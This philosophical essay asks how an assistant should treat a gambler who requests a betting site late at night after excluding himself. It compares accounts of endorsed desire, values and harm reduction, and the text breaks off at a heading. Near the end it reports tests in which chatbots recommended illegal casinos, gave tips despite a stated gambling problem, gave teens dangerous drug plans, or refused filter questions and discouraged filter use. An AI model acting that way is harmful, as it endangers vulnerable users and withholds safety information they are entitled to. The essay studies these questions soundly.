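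Such a commitment also qualifies Brown's point about behaviour. Paying for blocking software or signing an exclusion form reveals a good deal about what a person endorses, even though a pause in scrolling reveals little. Silva-Leander's *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2024) accepts Sen's criticism but still looks for a way to relate choices to the preferences behind them, without assuming that people consistently maximise anything. Choices that remove later choices seem a promising place to look for that relation.

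Self-exclusion from gambling offers some evidence of how well these arrangements work. Gamstop registrations last at least six months, and users cannot cancel them early. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues followed up 113 people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most gambled less and had fewer problems with it. Yet half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded, so enforcement cannot explain all of the benefit. People who also had treatment or joined self-help groups tended to do better. Some would presumably have improved without the scheme, since people who sign up are already trying to change.

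A barrier that people can get around may therefore be worth having. The evaluation described earlier found that few Gamstop users had turned to unlicensed operators, though others may have gambled in ways it did not count. Phone users also often keep screen-time limits that they cannot easily override. An assistant that keeps a promise to refuse is very easy to get around, because the gambler can open a different one, but the extra step might stop him on some nights.

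Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay that applies Frankfurt to phones and social media, warns against reading too much into acts of self-restraint. Addicted people also have moments of resolve, when they flush away the bottle or delete the dealer's number, and then give in. The essay asks whether a person's higher-order stance governs his behaviour steadily or only interrupts it occasionally. That is the right question for deciding whether he is addicted, but an assistant deciding whether to keep its promise needs to know only which desire he sided with. If he cannot keep to his decision alone, help is all the more useful to him.

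People also change their minds for good reasons, and a commitment with no way out could trap them. The gambler might take a job reporting on sport and need the odds for an article. One solution is for the assistant to agree to end the arrangement, but not until noon the next day. He will probably still want to end it then if he has reconsidered, and he may be glad he had to wait if he was acting on a craving.

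### When the craving changes his mind

By one in the morning, the gambler may no longer reject his craving, though the argument so far has assumed that he does. In a later essay, "Disordered Appetites", Watson argued that people who give in to an appetite have usually been tempted into cooperating with it rather than overpowered. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that addicted people's judgements fluctuate. When he takes the drug, a person may judge that doing so is best, and he may return to his former opinion once the craving has passed.

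If Levy is right, the gambler's judgement has changed by the time he asks for the site, so he is not acting against his better judgement. He might say sincerely that he has thought about it and that tonight he wants to be moved by his desire to bet. An assistant instructed to serve the desire he endorses would then have to give him the site.

The same difficulty also arises outside addiction. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a series during a coffee break but then comes to prefer watching another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she keeps to the plan without needing some burdensome way of forcing herself, but keeping to it means acting against what she now prefers. A helper who wants to be on her side has to decide whether to help her keep to the plan or watch the second episode.

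If the assistant always goes by the gambler's latest judgement, the view becomes hard to distinguish from serving his choice. A defender needs a reason to prefer his earlier judgement. He formed it when no craving was affecting his thinking, and he was considering months of his life, not one evening. But a calm person may forget how bad a craving feels and promise more than he can bear.

How long each judgement lasts may be a better guide. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on how economists might represent such people, distinguishes someone who alternates between several preferences from someone whose single preference changes with experience. Either person may or may not identify with what they come to prefer. If the gambler alternates, he will want to stop again tomorrow, as he did last week and the week before, but he won't if experience has changed him. An assistant that remembers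 earlier conversations might be able to tell which is happening, although his mood the next morning is a poor test by itself because it will depend partly on whether he won.

Someone still has to decide which conditions spoil a judgement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that data on people's choices mix their values with addictions, impulse purchases and social pressure. Economists have tried to separate them by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by adding preferences about preferences. The paper argues that each method relies on a standard from outside the data, because a ranking of options doesn't include a rule for which conditions disqualify a choice. An assistant that trusts what the gambler said at noon over what he says at night likewise relies on a theory of when people think well, which is plausible but did not come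 from the gambler.

Calm reflection can go wrong as well. The post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich's warning that nothing in Frankfurt's account protects higher-order judgements from ideas that harm the person who holds them. Stanovich compares self-criticism to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailor has to stand on some planks while replacing others, and the planks he stands on may be rotten. For example, a person may have rejected a desire only because others made him ashamed of it, and an assistant that helped him suppress it would add to the harm.

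### What the gambler would get

The gambler's endorsed desire is fairly easy to identify. He told the assistant that he wanted to stop and, on a separate occasion, he gave up access to every licensed site. So the assistant would decline to name an unlicensed one. It would probably withhold the odds too, although they are public, because he has made clear that he wants them for a bet. It would tell him that it was declining because of what he had said earlier, so that he could correct it if it had misunderstood. It would also offer to help him stop, for example by setting up blocking software. It would not give him false odds or contact his family, since he has asked for neither.

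His reply could change what the assistant should do. If he says that by "stop" he meant only that he wanted to stop losing money, the assistant has less reason to think he rejects the craving, although this doesn't explain the registration. If he says that he hates this and can't help it, he is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the case for refusing is at its strongest. If he says that he has changed his mind, the assistant cannot tell whether he has reconsidered or whether the craving has changed his judgement for the night. It could offer to discuss the bet at noon. The delay would make him miss one bet if he has really reconsidered, but helping him during a craving might lose him money he cannot afford to lose.

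That comparison makes waiting seem to do little harm, but an assistant that made everyone wait on those grounds would soon be intolerable. People say they want to stop doing many things. A dieter who asks for a cake recipe has not asked anyone to keep cake from her, and she would be right to resent an assistant that told her to wait until noon. The gambler did ask to be kept out, but he asked the licensed operators, not his assistant. If the assistant refused him, it would be acting on a commitment he made to someone else. The fairest thing it could do is ask him, at a calmer time, whether he wants it to refuse.

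## The view that what a person values or cares about counts, whatever its level

An assistant that served endorsed desires would side with the gambler's wish to stop being moved by his craving, because that wish is a desire about his desires. But if the craving already competes with a wish to refrain, this second-order desire seems to be just one more competitor, and being about another desire does not explain why it should win. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XII*, borrow an example from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, in which someone wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. Few people would think this second-order desire reflects her deepest commitments.

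According to the third answer, an assistant should look for what a person values or cares about, whatever its level. The gambler may want to stop because he loves his daughter and is behind with the rent, or only because a colleague sneered at betting. He has a second-order desire either way, but the assistant has much more reason to support it in the first case.

The philosophers who developed this idea were trying to explain free action, autonomy or moral responsibility, not how to help people. Their accounts can still guide a helper if acting for someone means acting on the motives that are most that person's own. But the philosophers disagree about which motives those are.

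### Who endorses the endorser?

Watson made the "one more desire" objection in "Free Agency" (1975). Frankfurt's wanton has no second-order volitions, but Watson asked whether a person could have them and still be a wanton about them, not caring which prevailed. The gambler might want to be moved by his desire to stop, because he has debts, and also by his desire to bet, because he admires people who take risks. He could have a third-order desire for one of these volitions to prevail, but he might not care about that desire either, and the same problem would arise at every higher level.

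Frankfurt had foreseen this regress in 1971 and argued that a person can end it by identifying himself "decisively" with one of his first-order desires, since he has then decided that no question about higher orders remains. Watson thought this reply either was lame or showed that levels of desire are not the basic idea. If being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment gives a desire its authority, the commitment need not be about a desire. The gambler could commit himself directly to a course of action, such as keeping his money.

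Holton explains that Frankfurt later compared identification to checking a sum. Someone who has checked his arithmetic several times may conclude that he would keep getting the same answer, which gives him a reason to stop. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but only for a person who expects no further conflict, and the gambler is still in conflict. Frankfurt proposed that people like him decide to embrace one desire over another. Holton points out that Frankfurt did not explain this decision in terms of desires, so Frankfurt seems to have abandoned his original project of explaining the will by desires alone.

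Frankfurt also replies that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no wish to change. This avoids the regress because the absence of a wish is not a further attitude that needs endorsing. Peeters, who examines this reply in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, finds it questionable how far Frankfurt solved the problem. One difficulty is that people can lack a wish to change for bad reasons. Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Velleman raised a similar worry about second-order volitions, which may come from depression or ennui. A gambler who has lost so often that he no longer imagines another life may have no wish to change, but a friend would not take that as a reason to find him a betting site.

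Frankfurt also treated wholeheartedness, or freedom from ambivalence, as an ideal. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. That seems right about gambling, since a man who is still torn about his betting is probably in a better position to stop than one who has accepted it.

### Judging a thing good

Instead of levels of desire, Watson distinguishes two sources of motivation. One is appetite and passion, which arise regardless of what a person thinks of their objects. The other is a person's judgment that something is worth doing, and Watson follows Plato in holding that to judge something good is already to want it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in it. More often, a person sees some value in what he wants, but his craving for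 it is stronger than the value he places on it.

The same want can come from different sources. A person may want to eat because they are hungry or because they think they should be well nourished. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, define a good and defensible life. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a worked-out view of this kind, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

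The regress has less force against this view, because a person can reject some of his values only on the basis of other values he holds. A man may stop valuing thrift because he has come to value generosity. If he rejected all his values at once, he would have no basis for rejecting them. So anyone who makes such judgements must stand by some of his values, but we cannot tell from this which ones. An assistant could still be relying on a value that the gambler is about to give up.

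On Watson's account, people usually ask themselves what to do rather than which of their desires should move them. If the gambler judges that he should keep his money, his reasons for keeping it are also reasons to want to be moved by the desire to keep it. Second-order volitions are a by-product of such judgements. Watson and Frankfurt will therefore usually side with the same desire in an unwilling addict. They differ over the man whose snobbery makes him want to lose his love of dance music, if he sees nothing worthwhile in losing it.

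People sometimes value satisfying an appetite. Watson observes that eating owes part of its value to hunger, and that many people would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. A gambler may likewise value the excitement of a race and think his life would be worse without it. But if he wants to bet only to quiet a craving, he has a reason to get rid of the craving, and betting is one of several ways to do that. An assistant could then serve him equally well by helping him get through the next half hour without betting.

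Watson recognised that a desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, which is one reason to consider what they think when they are calm. He also distinguished values from attitudes that a person holds only because of their upbringing. Someone may feel that divorce is wrong but see no justification for staying married, and a gambler's guilt could likewise come only from upbringing.

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, objects that calm judgment is not enough, because a man with a puritanical upbringing may soberly judge that sex is sinful and still not be speaking for himself. Watson's own essay includes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. Watson later found a different difficulty, allowing in a passage Holton quotes that a person might freely do something he does not think best because "it is fun, or thrilling". Much betting fits that description,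 so an assistant could not conclude that a bet was unfree, or not really the gambler's own, just because he thought there were better uses for his money.

### Policies that last

Bratman's solution relies on plans. He holds that a person endorses a desire when they have a policy of treating it, or what it is for, as a justification when deciding what to do. On this view, a person does not endorse a desire that moves them only because they want to be rid of it, so a man who bets to quiet a craving has not endorsed it.

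A policy gets its authority from connecting a person's decisions over time, so it needs no approval from a higher desire. The gambler's self-exclusion looks like such a policy, and an assistant can learn that he registered more easily than it can learn what he values deep down. A single request at one in the morning would look like a lapse unless he had given up the policy. But people can keep a policy out of stubbornness, long after they have stopped caring about what it was meant to protect.

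### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn (1884), Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck accepts the morality of the slave-owning society he grew up in and feels guilty about helping Jim. He sets out in a canoe to report him, but two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

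Huck's considered judgement is that he should hand Jim over, and he presumably wants to act on it. A helper who had to serve either his judgement or his second-order volition would have to help him betray Jim. Yet the motive he rejects is plainly the better one, and many readers think it is also more truly his.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that someone like Huck deserves praise because praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the whole personality. A motive is well integrated if its beliefs and desires are deep and do not conflict with other deep ones. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person during their travels, without ever reflecting on it, and his concern for Jim is deep while his racism is shallow. A desire can therefore belong to the whole person even if he rejects it on reflection.

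Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks this reading of the novel is wrong. Near the end, two conmen sell Jim's whereabouts to slave hunters, and he is locked in a cabin on a plantation. Huck could free him easily, but he goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan for an elaborate escape modelled on adventure stories. The boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and Jim badly hurts his teeth on a piece of brass they have hidden in his food. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Clarke concludes that, on the most plausible interpretation, Huck never sees Jim as a person in Arpaly's sense.

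Arpaly and Schroeder could make their philosophical point with an invented boy whose concern did run deep. The dispute about Huck matters more for anyone applying their theory, because one generous act is weak evidence of how deep a person's concern runs. Readers have Huck's own account of his thoughts and still disagree about him, and an assistant will usually know far less about its user.

The example also makes the helper's task look easier than it is. Anyone in the canoe with Huck ought to refuse to report Jim, for Jim's sake, whatever Huck's true self wanted. Readers who condemn slavery may also see Huck's kindness as part of his true self partly because they approve of it. According to a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom suggests that people's prior moral views determine what they regard as someone's true self.

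### Caring, and caring about the high

Sripada agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about Huck, but has a more definite account of what makes a motive someone's own. He thinks a person's deep self consists of what they care about. People who care about something want it for its own sake and want to go on caring about it. They tend to judge it good, and they feel better when it does well and worse when it does badly. If they could take a pill that removed the care, they would feel they were losing something, even if they thought it best to take the pill. Frankfurt also came to think that caring involves a commitment to one's own desire.

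Young children can care about things in this way, so caring does not require much reflection. A person can also be mistaken about what he cares about. His cares may conflict, and some may be bad for him or simply bad.

Sripada holds people responsible for an act if it expresses even one of their cares. A dieter who gives in to temptation may care deeply about her health, but her self-indulgence is part of her too. The unwilling addict presumably also cares about pleasure. Sripada excuses him because he ranks his health and his relationships far above the pleasure of the drug, so taking it does not express what matters to him.

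Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, points out that one can almost always describe an action so that it seems to come from something the person cares about, and gives the unwilling addict's interest in pleasure as an example. This is a serious problem for an assistant that has to choose which want to support. The gambler's bet may express his love of excitement, and quitting may express his love for his daughter. The assistant would also have to know how he ranks the two, and Sripada accepts that some people are torn between two rankings.

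Rudy-Hiller also imagines a Huck who overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over because he thinks he should. This Huck seems to deserve blame, even though the example assumes that nothing he cares about led him to do it. If people are responsible for their considered judgements in such cases, it would be odd for an assistant to dismiss those judgements as superficial whenever they don't match a person's feelings.

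McConnell objects that Sripada's theory gives the wrong result for many people who are struggling to recover. They often want to be high for its own sake, feel a loss at the thought of giving it up, and think and feel about it the way people do about things they care about. On Sripada's account, their relapses express a flaw in themselves, and they are responsible for relapsing. McConnell finds this hard to accept because a life of repeated relapse appears so miserable.

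McConnell suggests three replies Sripada could make. A care may be less authentic if it results from a drug's abnormal effect on the brain, though this depends on how craving works. People may be less responsible when they act on a care that conflicts with most of their other cares. Or someone may care about being high at some times and completely repudiate it at others, in which case his more stable cares are more plausibly his own.

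Whichever reply is best, McConnell's objection affects how an assistant should treat someone trying to quit. That person may be giving up something that matters to him, and an assistant that described his craving as an intruder would misunderstand that loss. The suggestion about stability is the easiest to apply, because an assistant that remembers several months of conversations could see which concerns recur.

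### Addiction as part of who someone is

A person may also value being an addict. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, argues that identity is part of why some people keep using drugs despite great harm to themselves. Drug use organises their days and is often how they made their friends. They may be unable to imagine who they would be without it, so recovery threatens their sense of self as well as their access to the drug.

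Pickard begins with non-addict identities. The psychologist Robert West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those people were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" had relapsed. The study was informal, and people who were more likely to succeed in quitting may also have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers. Larger studies by West and his colleagues also link non-addict identities with staying abstinent.

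Pickard's explanation is that people who value belonging to a group try to live up to its norms. One norm for ex-smokers is not to smoke, and one for addicts is to use drugs self-destructively, so someone who values being an addict has a motive to use drugs that way.

If the gambler is like this, he may care about being a gambler in every way that Sripada lists. An assistant could not serve his other cares just by blocking websites, because he would also need other people to spend time with and another way of thinking about himself. It should be wary of calling him a gambling addict, in case the label strengthens an identity that keeps him betting.

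### Rejecting a desire and still acting for it

Killmister describes people who reject a desire in one sense and endorse it in another. In one example, Sally thinks her fear of flying is irrational, since she happily drives every day and knows that flying is much safer. But she may also see the fear as an important part of who she is, and treat it as a good reason to drive instead. Killmister names such cases after the characters Woody Allen plays, who know that their neuroses are unreasonable and live by them anyway.

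Killmister therefore distinguishes whether a person thinks a desire is reasonable by her own standards from whether she treats it as a reason for action. One unwilling addict may see nothing wrong with wanting the drug but think that her health and job matter more. Another, whom Killmister calls "doubly unwilling", thinks the desire is unreasonable and denies that it gives her enough reason to take the drug. A third thinks the desire is unreasonable but still treats it as a reason for action. Killmister considers the doubly unwilling addict the least autonomous of the three, because she acts on a desire that she rejects in both ways.

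These people need different help. A gambler who enjoys betting but thinks the rent matters more might want strict limits, or a cheaper source of excitement. A doubly unwilling gambler will probably want treatment that weakens the desire. A man who says his fondness for hopeless long shots is idiotic may be describing himself with some affection. If so, an assistant that took his remark as a disavowal and refused to tell him the odds would have misunderstood him.

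### What the assistant would have to know

The accounts require different facts about the gambler, and he has not supplied most of them.

| Account | What the assistant would have to find out | When it would help him bet |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | What he judges worth doing when he is calm and honest with himself | If he judges that this bet is worth making |
| Bratman | Whether he has a policy about his desire to bet, and still holds it | If his policy lets the desire count in favour of betting |
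| Sripada | What he cares about, and how he ranks it | If what betting gives him matters more to him than what it costs |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | How deep each motive goes, and what it conflicts with | If the motive to bet fits better with the rest of him |
| Killmister | Whether he finds the desire reasonable, and whether he treats it as a reason | If he thinks he has most reason to bet, even on a desire he finds silly |

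What he has said and done so far favours refusal on most of these accounts. His registration suggests a policy, and people seldom bar themselves from something for months unless they see some value in doing without it. But further facts could lead the accounts to different conclusions. He might sincerely think betting is a waste of money, yet look forward to the bets he places with his brother more than anything else in his week. Watson's account would still favour refusal. Sripada's would require the assistant to take the bets seriously, although it might find that he cares about his brother's company and could enjoy it without betting.

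The accounts differ more sharply on a gambler who resembles Huck. He believes that a man should take risks, despises his own caution and wants to overcome it. Yet he feels relieved whenever a betting site is down, and he worries about his daughter each time he places a bet. He values betting in Watson's sense and endorses his desire to bet in Frankfurt's, so on either account the assistant should help him bet. On Sripada's account, or Arpaly and Schroeder's, his reluctance may be more truly his own, in which case the assistant should side with it.

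It would be risky for an assistant to set aside both the gambler's request and his considered opinion because of a theory about his feelings. If he protested, the assistant could put the protest down to his not knowing himself. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) criticises Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts, among others, for treating autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is a practical one, which leaves them ill equipped to explain how people claim autonomy, dispute it and settle the dispute. The gambler needs to be able to dispute what the assistant infers about him, so the assistant should mention that he has sounded relieved when he could not bet and ask what he makes of that.

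Even at one in the morning, the assistant could ask the original gambler why he wanted to stop. If he mentions his daughter or the rent, it has learned something he probably values and cares about, and it can help with the rent whether or not he bets.

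## The view that assistants should reduce harm without taking sides between desires

An assistant that aimed to reduce harm would not have to decide which of the gambler's wants to favour, as it would if it served his choice, his endorsed desire or his values. He will be worse off if he loses the rent tonight, whether he is an unwilling addict or a man who likes to bet, so the assistant would try to keep his losses small.

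### Where the idea comes from

Harm reduction means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring the person to give it up. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* traces the approach to clinics that supplied addicted people with narcotics in the early 1900s. According to *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice*, the modern approach began in the Netherlands in the 1970s, when the government started to recognise that strictly enforcing the drug laws was causing social harm. In the United States, people who used drugs organised to distribute sterile syringes themselves, and harm reduction gained wider support as a response to the early HIV epidemic. By 2020, about 86 countries had at least one harm reduction programme for drug use.

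Workers in these programmes try to meet people "where they are", starting from what each person is willing to do now. In *'It's Really About Wellbeing'*, a Canadian interview study, one participant recalls a client with a gambling problem who began by setting out what they would and would not do. Workers also do not make help conditional on abstinence. Another participant describes support groups where someone could turn up drunk or high for twenty years, and the others would only ask whether they were coming back tomorrow. They count any reduction in harm as a success, such as when a man who still injects heroin stops sharing needles. The *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guidelines for harm reduction* add that care should be given without moral judgement.

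One defence of these rules appeals to respect. *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration* describes harm reduction as valuing a patient's autonomy and helping him to think about his own goals. Another defence appeals to results, since fewer people will catch HIV or die if they can get help without first promising to stop. Both defences apply to most programmes, but they have different implications for a patient who never wants to stop. In *A qualitative exploration of health care workers' approaches to relational harm reduction*, seven HIV clinic workers, about 30% of those in the study, described harm reduction as a stepping stone to abstinence. Someone who cares only about results can think this way, and could even put pressure on patients if pressure worked, but someone who appeals to respect has to accept that a patient may have a different goal.

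If the case for harm reduction is based only on respect, an assistant must still decide which of the gambler's choices to respect. A case based on results avoids that problem, but it depends on evidence that the methods work.

### Needles, heroin and betting limits

Needle exchanges give people sterile equipment so they don't have to share it. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, a 2024 overview of reviews, includes fourteen on needle exchange, either alone or alongside treatment with drugs such as methadone. Ten reported benefits for at least some outcomes, such as HIV transmission or needle sharing. Three were inconclusive, and one, of low quality, found no significant benefit. Much of this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. For example, one hepatitis C review listed in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention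 of Common Infections Among Opioid Users* compared people who used exchanges with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Needle exchanges have better results for HIV than for hepatitis C. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* reports that American exchanges had little impact on hepatitis C, although a British study judged exchanges highly cost-effective against it. The difference may depend on whether an exchange also refers people to treatment. Forecasts can look more impressive than these results. *The costs and benefits of a prison needle and syringe program* uses a model to project that exchanges in Australian prisons would prevent 894 hepatitis C infections between 2025 and 2030, or 30% of the expected total.

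In heroin-assisted treatment, patients who have not responded to methadone, the usual substitute, inject pharmaceutical heroin supplied by a clinic. Switzerland began offering it in the mid-1990s, and Canada, Germany and several other countries followed. *'This is hardcore'*, a study of people using such a service in Middlesbrough, England, describes a six-month randomized British trial at three sites. Patients given pharmaceutical heroin reduced or stopped their use of street heroin and were more likely to stay in treatment than patients on standard substitutes.

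Researchers have run several other randomised trials, and *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* cites a 2011 review of eight. It also reports a study in which the share of participants with jobs rose from 4.4% to 10.6%. These results concern people for whom the usual treatment had failed, so they do not show what would happen if doctors gave heroin to anyone who asked for it.

The evidence on gambling limits is more mixed. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* describes a study in which casino, lottery and poker players spent less after setting a limit. But people who set limits may already have decided to cut back. To address this, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, randomly assigned new customers of a publicly governed Finnish operator to see either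 a prompt to set a deposit limit of any size or no prompt. The prompt made no difference to how much customers lost.

A limit that the customer chooses may be too high to help. In *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, Norwegian gamblers who set higher loss limits in 2021 tended to gamble more heavily in 2023 and were at greater risk of problems. People who plan to bet a lot will naturally choose high limits, so this does not show that the limits caused the heavier gambling.

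Compulsory limits may work better. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a literature review that concluded from Norway's experience that they might be the only effective kind. The review also warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated operators. In a survey of 2,352 customers of the Norwegian operator Norsk Tipping, very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit. However, a survey of current customers would miss anyone who had left for good.

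So the most promising limits are the ones customers cannot decline, and these are hard to defend on the grounds of respecting customers' choices. An assistant can suggest a limit but cannot enforce one, so it is more like the Finnish prompt than the Norwegian cap.

### Rules for an assistant

An assistant that borrowed these methods would answer questions about safety. Someone who asks if two drugs are dangerous together may take them even if he gets no answer, and he is safer with a correct one. The assistant would avoid shaming him, because a person who expects a lecture will leave out the facts that matter most.

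It would also offer steps smaller than quitting. The gamblers in *I Don't Have Any Limits* describe limits they set for themselves, such as the number of outings a month, the length of each session or the amount they spend. One 28-year-old who scored in the problem gambling range on a standard questionnaire advises going no more than once a month.

The assistant should keep treatment easy to find. It can say once where help is available and return to the subject if the person shows interest. If he then seeks treatment in the United Kingdom, NICE's *Gambling-related harms* (2025) covers how health and social care staff should identify, assess and treat people whose gambling harms them.

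Finally, the assistant must not promote the behaviour, and rough arithmetic can help to distinguish promoting it from reducing its harm. Suppose the gambler has a 50% chance of betting tonight and would lose £400 if he did, an expected loss of £200. Advice to put the rent money out of reach might reduce what he would lose by betting to £150. Even if the advice reassured him and raised the chance of a bet to 60%, his expected loss would fall to £90. Naming a betting site might raise the chance to 90% and leave the possible loss at £400, for an expected loss of £360. These figures are invented, and an assistant could only guess at the real ones, but it can consider both whether its help makes a bet more likely and whether it makes the bet less damaging.

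### How chatbots have answered

The published test closest to the invented gambler's case is small. In September 2025, a reporter for the technology site CNET asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, and then asked for betting advice again. Freeman News' *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) recounts that both gave him tips without acknowledging the problem. Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane University, thought the models had probably given his first request more weight than his mention of problem gambling.

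Gambling counsellors found fault even with answers to direct questions about gambling problems. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, a 2025 study, put nine prompts based on a screening questionnaire to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Twenty-three treatment professionals compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. They slightly preferred Llama's, but their criticisms of the two models included wordiness, language that a client could easily misread, and encouragement to go on gambling.

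Tests in 2026 have mostly measured whether chatbots direct people to places to bet. CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation of Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. All five recommended illegal casinos when prompted, and only two told users what to do if they were worried about their gambling. In the European test described earlier, Peigné and Portocarrero found that three-quarters of replies recommended unlicensed sites and Claude was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming them. Tupikova reports that three of the ten assistants in the Dutch test listed unlicensed casinos as legal.

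In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) ran a more systematic test. They told five chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's free model) that the user lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the odds and a place to bet. Texas law prohibits betting on elections, though whether federal law exempts prediction markets is in dispute. Each chatbot answered ten times, and in 48 of the 50 runs it sent the user to a prediction market. Fewer than half of the answers mentioned the Texas prohibition, even though all five chatbots mentioned it when asked about it directly.

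Assistants have caused problems by refusing drug questions as well as by helping too much. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, put twelve questions to four models in July 2025. Most of the questions concerned wheel filters, small devices that reduce infections by removing impurities from crushed tablets before a person injects them. They scored the answers against advice from established harm reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22%, and Llama 4 18%.

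DeepSeek and Llama refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek also told the user that filters were highly discouraged, which could lead someone to inject without one. It also told the user that they were not alone and that asking for help was a sign of strength, so someone grading only for kindness would have missed the dangerous advice. ChatGPT-4o mistakenly recommended a syringe too small for many tablets. Newer models have since replaced all four, and Choo and colleagues did not test any of them in longer conversations.

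Triguero Roura and Mauro surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 for *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (2026) and found that 32% had used generative AI for information about drugs or alcohol. Of those, 93% had asked about risks or other consequences, and about half about the substances themselves, for example about doses. The sample came from an online panel, so the 32% figure may be too high. They also mention news reports of a young adult who died of an overdose after using AI to learn about drugs.

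An answer does not count as harm reduction just because it includes a warning. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports on a 2025 test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them about the risks but still gave some of them detailed, personal plans for using drugs. The researchers classed more than half of its 1,200 responses as dangerous.

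Advice about quitting can be dangerous too. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately* describes a test in which clinicians judged an AI program's answers to fourteen questions about addiction. The article notes that the program did not warn that withdrawal from alcohol or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can be fatal without medical supervision. An assistant that simply sided with a heavy drinker's wish to stop could encourage him to stop overnight.

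All these tests assess what chatbots write and don't measure whether the people who read it come to less harm. In April 2026, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reported no known studies evaluating language models as dedicated harm reduction tools in addiction care.

### Helping with what he wants to give up

Critics of harm reduction say the helper becomes complicit. A nurse who gives someone a clean needle makes it easier for him to inject heroin. Her defenders reply that he would have injected anyway, perhaps with a used needle, so she changes only his risk of infection. A heroin clinic is a harder case because it supplies the drug, but its heroin replaces a more dangerous street supply. This defence fails if the assistant gives the gambler the name of an unlicensed site. He may not bet at all without it, and the site has fewer protections than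 the licensed ones that have barred him.

Another worry is that calm, practical help makes the behaviour seem normal, so that more people take it up or fewer give it up. Patients in the heroin trials used less street heroin, but the trials cannot show how a programme affects people outside it. The worry is stronger for an assistant than for a clinic, because people who come to a needle exchange already inject, whereas an assistant answers anyone, including teenagers who are only curious. An assistant can limit the danger by answering questions about risk when asked, without volunteering methods or praising the behaviour, but it cannot remove the danger entirely, because some of what makes drug use safer also makes it easier.

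The unwilling addict may object that he asked for help to stop, and the helper is offering to make him safer. In practice he can often have both. *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration* notes that abstinence can be one of the goals of harm reduction, as long as it is not a condition of getting help. In *Navigating transitions into, through, and beyond peer worker roles*, one worker recalls a "very sharp divide between recovery and harm reduction", but all three workers in the study came to accept a harm reduction approach. An assistant could likewise help a gambler to stop and limit the harm on the nights when he fails.

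Harm reduction does not fully give the unwilling addict what he wants. It separates a behaviour from its harmful consequences and tries to reduce the consequences, but Frankfurt's addict hates being moved by the craving at all. A gambler who resolved not to bet and loses £20 instead of £400 has still broken his resolution, and he may not regard the evening as a success. An assistant that did would be taking sides, because it would be giving his money more weight than his self-control.

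A defender of this view could let the gambler decide what counts as harm. If he counts the bet itself as harm, the assistant has a reason to help him avoid betting altogether, and its advice will be much like that of an assistant serving his endorsed desire. Both assistants then face the same difficulty, because he may judge the harm differently at one in the morning.

### Who gains from the advice

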